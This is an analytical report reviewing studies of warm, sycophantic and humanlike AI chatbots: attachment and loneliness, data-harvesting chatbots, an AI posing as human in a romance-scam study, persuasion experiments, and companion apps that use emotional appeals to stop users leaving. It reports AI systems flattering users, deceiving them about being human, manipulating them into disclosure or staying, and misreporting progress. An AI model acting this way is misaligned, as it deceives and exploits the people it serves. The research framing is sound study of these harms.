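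Agreement can therefore draw people towards an AI without any instruction to be friendlier, and it may have caused some of the attachment in Kirk's trial. The experiment doesn't fully separate agreement from warmth, because agreeing with someone tends to sound kind whatever the instructions on tone, but it makes it harder to attribute attachment to warmth alone. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

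### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Kirk's findings on attachment contrast with those of an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results.

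The two trials conflict less than they seem to. An engaging voice is a weaker intervention than a model that claims feelings and a life story. Fang and colleagues also split participants among nine combinations of voice and topic, with about 109 people in each, so they could have missed effects as small as many of Kirk's. Neither trial found that a more engaging or friendlier chatbot made people more or less lonely.

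The link between heavy use and loneliness is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also showed more dependence, but the researchers hadn't assigned those attitudes either.

The companion report by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, suggests that average results can hide the users of most concern. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users, focusing on voice mode. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and signs of dependence were most common among the heaviest users. Even among users chosen for very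 heavy use of voice mode, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

### Taking a break from AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block access. The two-week group became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group's emotional state didn't change significantly.

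This weakens the case that friendliness is the main problem, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas during the break, instead of asking ChatGPT as usual. An assistant can replace that kind of contact just by being useful and always available, and making it less warm would change neither.

The effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which adds some doubt even though the researchers adjusted for it. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their usual daily use made no difference. That fits the idea that habits built over months matter more than hours of use.

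### When reliance becomes overreliance

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on companion apps. One study found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, texting daily with a companion helped less than texting with another person, but the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

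Longer studies are less encouraging but harder to interpret. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained more socially engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those with less in-person contact had lower wellbeing. The link was very small, and the researchers measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or filled the time of people who already had few. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a year-long survey of 2,149 people that raises similar concerns, but it didn't assign chatbot use at random either.

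Researchers also need a way to tell a harmful bond from a meaningful one. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. It doesn't set a limit on the amount of emotional support a person should get from an AI. A person may be fine talking to a companion every evening, but may be overreliant if they can't make a decision without consulting it.

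Nguyen and colleagues looked for behaviours associated with overreliance in 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out role-play. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12. The sample is small and limited to people willing to share their chats, and transcripts can't show everything that happens in someone's life. Still, the gap between 63.2% and 10.5% is a reason not to treat every sign of attachment as harm. The researchers recommend that companies respond to patterns that recur and compound, such as growing distress combined with less contact with other people, rather than to a single affectionate message.

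## Friendliness in persuasion and social engineering

Social engineering means getting people to give up information, access or money by exploiting their trust. One definition in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes deceiving someone "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". Nobody in the month-long trials tried to exploit the attachment they measured, but a fraudster would. Warm language probably helps with some kinds of social engineering. It seems to make people less guarded about what they reveal and may make them more willing to do a favour, but it does much less to change what they believe.

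### Chatbots built to collect personal details

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot ran on one of three openly available language models and took one of four approaches, with about 125 people per approach. One approach was ordinary conversation, and the researchers designed the other three to collect personal details. Participants thought they were just trying out a chatbot and learned the real purpose afterwards.

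| Approach | What the chatbot did | Details people gave | How people saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally and rarely asked for details | Fewest, often close to none | Low risk |
| Direct | Asked openly for details | Most, level with user-benefit | High risk, and less trusted than benign or reciprocal |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | Most, level with direct | High risk, and less trusted than benign |
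| Reciprocal | Helped and asked, but also offered empathy, reassurance and relatable stories | More than benign, fewer than direct or user-benefit | Least risky of the three that collected details, and trusted about as much as benign |

Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from hobbies to credit card numbers. Zhan and colleagues plotted the totals but did not list averages. More than 90% of people who talked to one of the three data-collecting chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24% of people shown a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for their details.

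The paper's abstract describes social strategies like the reciprocal one as the most effective, yet the two blunter approaches, direct and user-benefit, collected significantly more data. However, people lied less to the reciprocal chatbot. The researchers checked a sample of participants, mostly against their records at the recruitment company, and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. Zhan and colleagues sum this up as "less but more truthful data". A fraudster who needs a real date of birth might well prefer that, but the totals include both true and false details, so they don't show which approach collected the most true ones.

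The reciprocal chatbot may have drawn out more details than the benign one only because it asked for them, rather than because of its empathy. The benign chatbot hardly ever asked. The user-benefit chatbot is a better comparison because, like the reciprocal one, it helped people before asking, and it asked about as often. The reciprocal chatbot got fewer details than the user-benefit one, but people felt safer with it and were less inclined to lie.

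Warm phrases may not fully explain this either. Participants said the reciprocal chatbot's questions followed from the conversation, whereas the blunter chatbots would break off to ask for a name and age. They expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots ("I felt like I was being interrogated", one said) and a fifth of those with user-benefit chatbots, but in none with reciprocal ones. A few found the reciprocal chatbot's relatable stories "inauthentic", but nobody complained about its supportive manner.

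Users of ordinary chatbots also say they share more when they perceive empathy. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said this, and some had described grief or trauma. A few kept to text because they thought a voice conversation would absorb them and lead them to say too much. Participants were explaining their own behaviour, and the effect may be smaller than they think. In the month-long trial, friendly models made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts.

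### A week with a false friend

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks becoming a stranger's friend or partner online, then steer the person into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Traffickers had forced many of the insiders to work in scam compounds. One survivor described copying and pasting scripted messages and learning to provide "emotional value" to targets. People were producing this scripted empathy before language models took over some of the writing. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

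The researchers then tested whether an AI could win trust as well as a person. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI instructed to deny being one. Both partners were supportive and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

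Volunteers trusted the AI significantly more than the human partner overall, especially on measures of emotional trust and connection. The AI's lead on reliability and on trust in online communication was not statistically significant. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, while the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. One said it "made me feel heard and understood".

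That remark suggests that a feeling many experiments treat as a benefit can also help a fraudster, but the study doesn't show that warmth caused the extra compliance. Both partners were supposed to be warm. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have preferred. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part during their working day, so they may have been less attentive than the AI or a practised scammer. With only 22 people, the result would have changed considerably if a few had decided differently about the app.

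The volunteers' mistaken belief that they were talking to a human also matters. Earlier experiments found that the same sympathetic words comfort people more when they think a human wrote them. An assistant that openly identifies itself as AI lacks that advantage, so the 46% is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT.

### Changing beliefs without rapport

If warmth generally helped persuasion, removing it should make a chatbot less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined which parts of a conversation reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a GPT-4 model that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

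| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers said in advance that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

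Only the version without evidence did reliably worse than the original. In that version the AI relied much more on stories and metaphors, which didn't make up for the missing facts. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Just the facts*, reported no effect without evidence. The later version found an effect of 3.8 points, which is small but statistically significant. Some of that effect may have nothing to do with persuasion, since people in the second experiment who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their rating by 1.4 points.

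In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, rapport had even less time to develop. A single message tailored to the person's reasons for believing the theory reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 points for a full conversation.

These comparisons don't rule out a modest contribution from rapport. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. An AI told to inform people may also remain polite. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab that a version instructed to drop the rapport-building had worked just as well, but he guessed that a rude one would do worse. Courtesy may therefore be necessary even if extra warmth adds little.

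A more human manner doesn't seem to make AI more persuasive either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people in either a neutral or a human-like conversational style. They introduced it to some people as an AI and to others as an expert, whom many took to be human. Neither the style nor the label significantly changed how well it persuaded people. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, by about 5.

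### Listening first, or saying "Great question"

Politics is a harder test because many political disagreements are about values, and facts can't settle them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Each AI model argued for a set position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.34 percentage points compared with people who had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, or 27% more.

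One of the other strategies, deep canvassing, comes from door-to-door campaigning. The persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before offering any arguments. Few political persuasion techniques are closer to saying "I hear you", but it did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

Listening may have failed partly because it left less time for making checkable claims. Strategies with more of these claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Deep canvassing may also work better for a human volunteer on a doorstep, who has visibly made an effort to be there. The result shows only that an AI gained nothing by listening first in a short conversation, so people may still care whether anyone listens to them.

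Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI might out-argue even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI was more persuasive than competitive debaters, including four world champions. This result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove that information was the reason the AI won.

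A reserved chatbot isn't necessarily safe. The "facts" in these political conversations were checkable claims, and many were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. A voter may be in more danger from a dry chatbot that recites false statistics than from a sympathetic one that offers no information.

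*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing ordinary stock phrases. The researchers asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning flood barriers, where experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, making the same points to everyone. The neutral version went straight to its answer. The warm version opened with one of three fixed greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emoji.

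On its own, the warm style made the assistant less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less, on a scale of 0 to 100, than with the neutral version. The greetings and emoji made no detectable difference to trust or to people's decisions about the budget. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds. This suggests that even an assistant without pleasantries has considerable influence over a question people know nothing about.

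The finding that warmth reduces persuasion is less certain. The effect largely disappeared when the assistant also tailored its explanations to people's jobs and hobbies, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the replies. People also rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm. Since nobody in the scenario was upset, the test covers habitual praise better than habitual sympathy.

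### Beliefs, secrets and favours

The persuasion experiments mostly measured what people thought, while Zhan and Gressel measured what people handed over or agreed to do. That difference can explain most of the apparent conflict. A fact about the photographs can help someone decide whether the Moon landings were faked, but kindness isn't evidence either way. When people decide whether to tell a stranger their date of birth, though, they have to judge the stranger, and kindness looks like evidence that the stranger can be trusted.

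In Cheng's experiment on flattering advice, a friendlier tone slightly raised trust in the model but had no detectable effect on people's view of the dispute. Yazan's fixed greetings didn't raise trust even that much, perhaps because praise for a question reveals little about the speaker's intentions.

Romance-baiting scams combine the two kinds of influence. Weeks of feigned affection make the victim willing to open an investment account as a favour, but affection alone doesn't convince them that the investment is making money. To persuade them of this, the scammers show them fabricated profits and often let them withdraw a small sum.

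This explanation is plausible but unproven. None of these studies varied warmth alone and measured both belief and disclosure. The evidence on disclosure is also weaker, since Zhan's reciprocal approach included much more than warm phrases and Gressel's study compared an AI with people. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant, add "I hear you" for half of them, and have it both dispute something the user believes and ask for a detail it doesn't need. On present evidence, I'd expect the phrase to affect disclosure more than belief.

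### What an honest assistant shares with a scammer

A scammer can use the same words as an honest assistant. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, covering the stages before any request for money. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, although one caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams. Tax scammers threaten people, whereas the early messages in a romance scam are friendly and supportive, so a filter that blocked them would also block many sincere messages.

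A scammer's sympathy differs from an AI assistant's because it involves deception and serves a different aim. ChatGPT doesn't normally pretend to be a lonely software engineer, as a scammer might. When it opens an answer about a spreadsheet with "that sounds frustrating", it usually goes on to discuss the spreadsheet, and the sympathy doesn't prepare the user for a hidden request. Doctors and good friends use the same phrase, so the fact that scammers use it too doesn't make it manipulation.

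An honest assistant, like Zhan's reciprocal chatbot, can make disclosure feel safe. This is often useful. Someone who asks about a rash may need to mention an embarrassing medicine, and a little warmth could make that easier. But the same person may also share irrelevant details about their marriage or employer, and the company running the assistant may keep them. If the sympathetic tone leads people to assume that their words will go no further, their trust is misplaced, even if every answer is accurate and nobody intended to deceive them.

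Companies can also move closer to social engineering without lying about what the assistant is. Some companion apps, for example, use emotional appeals to discourage people from leaving, which lets the company profit from the user's goodwill.

Scripted sympathy can also make people wary. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without addressing the problem that caused it. Many customers have learned the same suspicion from dealing with help desks. Caring phrases seem most likely to lower people's defences when they come with useful help, as they did with the reciprocal chatbot.

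Turning down the warmth of their own assistant doesn't protect users from a stranger's chatbot on WhatsApp, because the setting has no effect on that chatbot. Users might tell their own assistant less after the change, but none of these studies tested that. Limiting what assistants ask for would address the problem more directly. The benign chatbot in Zhan's experiment collected so little mainly because it rarely asked, and developers could set the same limit on an assistant with a warm manner.

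## Who gains and who loses when warmth is the default

A default manner applies to everyone who never changes it, including people who want opposite things from an assistant. Many experiments on warm chatbots recruited only people in Britain or the United States and reported the average reaction. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied 3,500 people in ten countries for *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Making a chatbot more humanlike led people to write more but not to trust it more, and reactions seemed to vary between countries.

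### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

In the first of two experiments, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. They lived in the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. About 76% said they would like future AI to be even more humanlike.

When people were asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, so the answers don't suggest that people wanted more sympathy. A language model sorted the answers and matched human coders only moderately well, but the gap between the first two figures and the last two is wide.

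The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied human touches and sociability separately. The human touches included a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. Sociability meant instructions to be warm and empathetic, ask friendly follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style.

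The researchers measured trust partly with money. Each participant received 100 points, convertible to cash, and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent nearly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either.

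Engagement did rise. A typical user of the most humanlike version sent more messages than about 60% of users of the least humanlike one. The chatbot also wrote more in the humanlike versions, which may have led people to write more.

Brazil and Japan stood out. In Brazil, humanlike design increased engagement, self-reported trust, the wish to use the chatbot again and the sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, the last three fell among people whose chatbot had humanlike features but stayed factual and task-oriented. The Japanese result is therefore weak evidence about warmth, although the paper's discussion treats it as a reaction to humanlike design in general.

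Both results need repeating. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared three versions with the plainest one on six measures in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five of those would look significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

The researchers, three of whom work for Google, argue against blanket restrictions on humanlike AI. Their results support that position for small talk about food. Deciding whether to believe a chatbot about chest pain involves a different kind of trust from deciding whether it will share points.

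### Lonely and distressed users

Warmth may matter most to people who are struggling. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of AI support for social anxiety in which people with severe symptoms came to trust the AI because it seemed empathetic and didn't judge them. People with milder symptoms trusted it less because of its inaccuracy, poor memory and shallow grasp of their situation.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on diaries from 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and on visits to their homes and workplaces. Participants whose lives were unpredictable because of money, housing or a lack of support were more likely to use AI for emotional matters, and they reported the largest gains in their ability to shape their lives. One of them, Angela, had several jobs, had recently lost a parent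 and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "personal trainer", her "nutritionist" and her "advisor".

These users also forgave mistakes. A business owner named Rhonda asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her escape a religious cult.

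Beacock and colleagues recorded the gains people perceived and didn't vary how warm the chatbots were. Still, their findings are troubling alongside the Oxford experiments, in which warmth added the most errors when users were sad. Distressed users may get more comfort from a warm default than anyone else, but they may also get more wrong answers and take longer to stop using the chatbot because of them.

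Some people who want emotional support don't want it to be soothing. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes people who built their own support chatbots and asked for candid, emotionally intense replies. One made a chatbot play a roommate they had argued with and told it to be argumentative and disrespectful. Participants who built characters like this often found them "too neutral and calm".

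### Autistic users

Researchers have found that some autistic people want plain, explicit language and others value a patient listener, and the two wishes are compatible. The 11 autistic adults interviewed for *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) wanted concise, unambiguous replies, bullet points and a warm tone, preferences similar to those in earlier studies. A user who dislikes "I hear you" may therefore still want a kind reply and object only to the padding.

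*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr. Many users valued ChatGPT's patience. They didn't have to mask (hide autistic traits to fit in), and one noted that it "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Another told ChatGPT they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and said the reply helped.

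The same posts describe harm from agreement. Some users said ChatGPT had treated their guesses about medical symptoms as facts, and one warned others against using it for self-diagnosis because it was "coded to agree with you". Ma and colleagues want designers to separate emotional validation from fact-checking. These posts can't show how common either experience is, since people choose what to post.

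An assistant could adapt to users who say they are autistic, but this can backfire. In the Spock study, six models gave such users more cautious advice, steering them away from social risks. Three of the 11 people interviewed found the tone of replies to autistic users infantilising. Several liked the step-by-step instructions, while others thought it condescending to assume that they needed extra help. The researchers picked the example replies by hand, and they note that no large dataset compares how autistic and other people rate chatbot replies.

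Asking each person what they prefer is safer than guessing from a diagnosis. The test prompt in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), for example, lists the user's preferred tone, format and level of detail separately from their neurotype.

Designers may not think to ask whether users want warmth. Some of the chatbot creators interviewed for *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) saw emotional responsiveness as human and treated plainness as a fault. One thought that "robotic, monotonic advice" would make a bot seem less human, but some users might prefer that.

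### People with a task to finish

The best evidence on people using an assistant at work is indirect. Kirk's month-long trial found friendly models no more helpful than cool ones, but its participants were discussing their lives or politics. Some of Beacock's participants described gains at work that came from finishing tasks. Valerie, who works in budgeting, said AI had given her time for two-hour lunches with colleagues.

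Two studies of other practical tasks suggest that people want a little friendliness but not much. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* randomly assigned people to polite or direct versions of a chatbot that encouraged breast cancer screening. About 13% of comments from the polite groups called it warm, caring or friendly, compared with 7% from the direct groups. Many people in every group praised the chatbot for getting to the point, but some who used a direct version wanted a friendlier introduction. One person in the control group found the chatbot cold and said it could at least have started with "Hi".

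The manner people prefer also depends on the task. Before trying an AI tour guide for driverless taxis, participants in *RideGuide* leaned towards chatbots that focus on information, averaging 2.83 on a scale from 1 (information) to 7 (conversation). After the ride, they averaged 3.75 when asked about such a guide. The same person might want a chatty guide in a taxi and a terse assistant at the office.

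Workers lose a little time whenever a reply opens with sympathy they don't want. A 15-word sentence takes about four seconds to read, so 40 a day would waste about two and a half minutes. Complaints about GPT-5.2 suggest that the irritation may matter more than the lost time.

### People who enjoy praise

Cheng's participants rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones, so it is common to like being agreed with. But these experiments didn't track people who especially enjoy praise to see whether they keep enjoying it, and the only evidence on that is anecdotal.

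TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* quotes several people who like being encouraged. Claire considers ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust but enjoys its approval "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Jade sent an AI a photo of the night sky, and its enthusiasm made her more excited about the stars. Nadia had an exam three weeks after her father died, and found that Claude gave her the right mix of grief counselling and revision help.

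Everyone in the article who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult time eventually found its validation hollow or exaggerated. Luca turned down its personality settings. Abbey had felt "seen" when ChatGPT criticised her manager, until she pasted in a conversation and it mistakenly took the manager's side. The journalist had sought out people who enjoyed the encouragement, so we can't tell from their stories how many users do. In *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, Eastwood (2026) complains instead that asking for less servility only produced more.

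Jade and Abbey both enjoyed the responses they got at first, but Jade's were warm while Abbey's were sycophantic. Enthusiasm about the stars does no harm, but agreement can hurt someone outside the conversation. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports an example from Cheng's research in which a user had kept somebody waiting on a video call for 30 minutes because the user wanted to see them suffer. Some models gave critical responses, but others gave responses suggesting that the user was merely setting a boundary. The user may have liked that answer, but it did not help the person left waiting.

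### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Companies that profit from longer conversations have a reason to make leaving feel awkward. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

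Five of the apps answered 37.4% of 1,000 farewells with an emotional appeal. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The audit can't show whether the other companies wrote these appeals into their apps or training produced them.

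To test whether such appeals work, the researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

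| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
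| Pleading that the companion exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. According to the paper's abstract, the appeals increased engagement "by up to 14×", which refers to the number of messages. The most effective appeal kept people about 82 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages in reply to the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after an appeal. In about 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite about it, including one who told the companion, "You have been more than enough."

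The most effective reply was also the least affectionate: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't seem to need much rapport. Pleading, a clear case of relationship-seeking, extended conversations the least and made people much more inclined to quit.

### Would the same appeals pay for a general assistant?

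De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because these apps sell a continuing relationship, unlike assistants such as ChatGPT. Someone who has just used an assistant to fix a spreadsheet will probably close the window without saying goodbye. Even in the three sets of social chatbot conversations they checked, only 12–23% of conversations included a farewell. A general assistant would therefore have few chances to plead with departing users to stay.

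A curiosity hook would transfer more easily to assistants like ChatGPT because it can work without a goodbye or an emotional bond. The teaser-style endings that OpenAI reduced in March 2026 resemble one, since they offer something more just as the answer ends. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test such endings, so their effect on ChatGPT users is unknown.

A companion app that shows advertisements can earn more from every extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing in a longer conversation and benefits only if the customer renews, so it has good reason to make its assistant pleasant but little reason to make it discourage users from ending a conversation. If the company starts selling advertisements, its incentives become more like those of the companion app's maker.

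An overbearing tone can drive customers away. In the imagined-app experiment, pleading raised people's intention to quit by 24 points, and refusing to let them go raised it by 28. Both also made people more inclined to warn others about the app. The participants were reacting to a single message from a fictional company, but some real customers cancelled ChatGPT over GPT-5.2's tone. TechRadar's journalist also knows of people who have given up AI altogether because they find its manner nauseating. In Kirk's trial, people liked the friendliest model less than the moderately friendly one.

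Clumsy appeals seem to hurt companies more than subtle ones. The hint about one more thing kept people longest and made them no more likely to quit or complain. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would count this as a success, even though users had stayed after they meant to leave.

### How an average can hide a minority

A company choosing a default usually looks at what most users prefer. *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma* reports a survey that asked people which words should describe an asthma chatbot. "Reassuring" got 343 votes, "friendly" 316 and "direct" 164. People could choose several words, so some may have wanted both reassurance and directness. But a designer who followed the vote would build a reassuring chatbot, and might overlook what the people who chose "direct" wanted.

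Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests a warm default on 100 people. Eighty of them like it a little better than a plain one and rate it 1 point higher. The other 20 find it patronising and rate it 3 points lower. The average change is:

(80 × 1 − 20 × 3) ÷ 100 = +0.2 points

The warm default wins the test, although each of the 20 people who dislike it loses three times as much as each of the other 80 gains. If those 20 then leave, the average among the remaining users rises to +1, so the company's next satisfaction survey improves even though it has lost a fifth of its users.

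Ratings can also miss people who are badly served without knowing it. A grieving user who gets a kind but wrong answer about a medicine may be among the satisfied 80. According to a podcast from the Ryan Institute at Northwestern University, 4% of American adults use AI for companionship, friendship or romance. These users could react very strongly to a change of tone and still barely affect the average rating.

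A plain default would also leave 80 people one point worse off each. The company could do better by keeping the warm default and letting people turn it down. If all 20 did so and were then as content as with the plain version, the average gain would rise from 0.2 points to 0.8. If only five found the control, it would rise to 0.35.

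## What ChatGPT's warmth setting changes

A control for turning warmth down helps only people who find it, and only if it changes what bothers them. ChatGPT has had one since 19 December 2025. OpenAI describes it as a way to make replies sound more or less warm, without mentioning whether it affects how much ChatGPT agrees with the user.

### Four characteristics and seven styles

The warmth setting is in ChatGPT's Personalization menu, under the heading Characteristics. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. A broader option above these, "Base style and tone", offered the default and six alternatives by late 2026: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also write custom instructions, and ChatGPT's memory adds saved details about them.

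Reporters disagreed about which complaint the control was meant to address. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) presented it as good news for users who found ChatGPT "rude or sassy" and wanted more warmth. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* (2025) recommended it to people who found the chatbot sycophantic. A tone control suits the first complaint, but it doesn't necessarily fix sycophancy, because a calmer reply can flatter the user just as much.

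The four controls have hardly changed since their release. In June 2026 OpenAI still warned on its help page that they might not have reached everyone, but it had removed the notice by September. Komando (2026) describes the same controls and levels in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, written in late October after GPT-6 had arrived.

More and Less adjust ChatGPT's default tone, but OpenAI has since changed that default and replaced the model several times. Someone who chose Less in December 2025 may be getting a different amount of warmth today without having changed the setting.

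### OpenAI's job-interview example

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how ChatGPT might answer a request for tips on preparing for a job interview at both warmth levels.

| | More warmth | Less warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening** | "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way" | None |
| **Advice** | Have a few strong stories, practise out loud, show curiosity about the team | Research the company, practise answers to common questions, have relevant examples, bring questions about the role, confirm the logistics |
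| **Length** | 26 words | 26 words |

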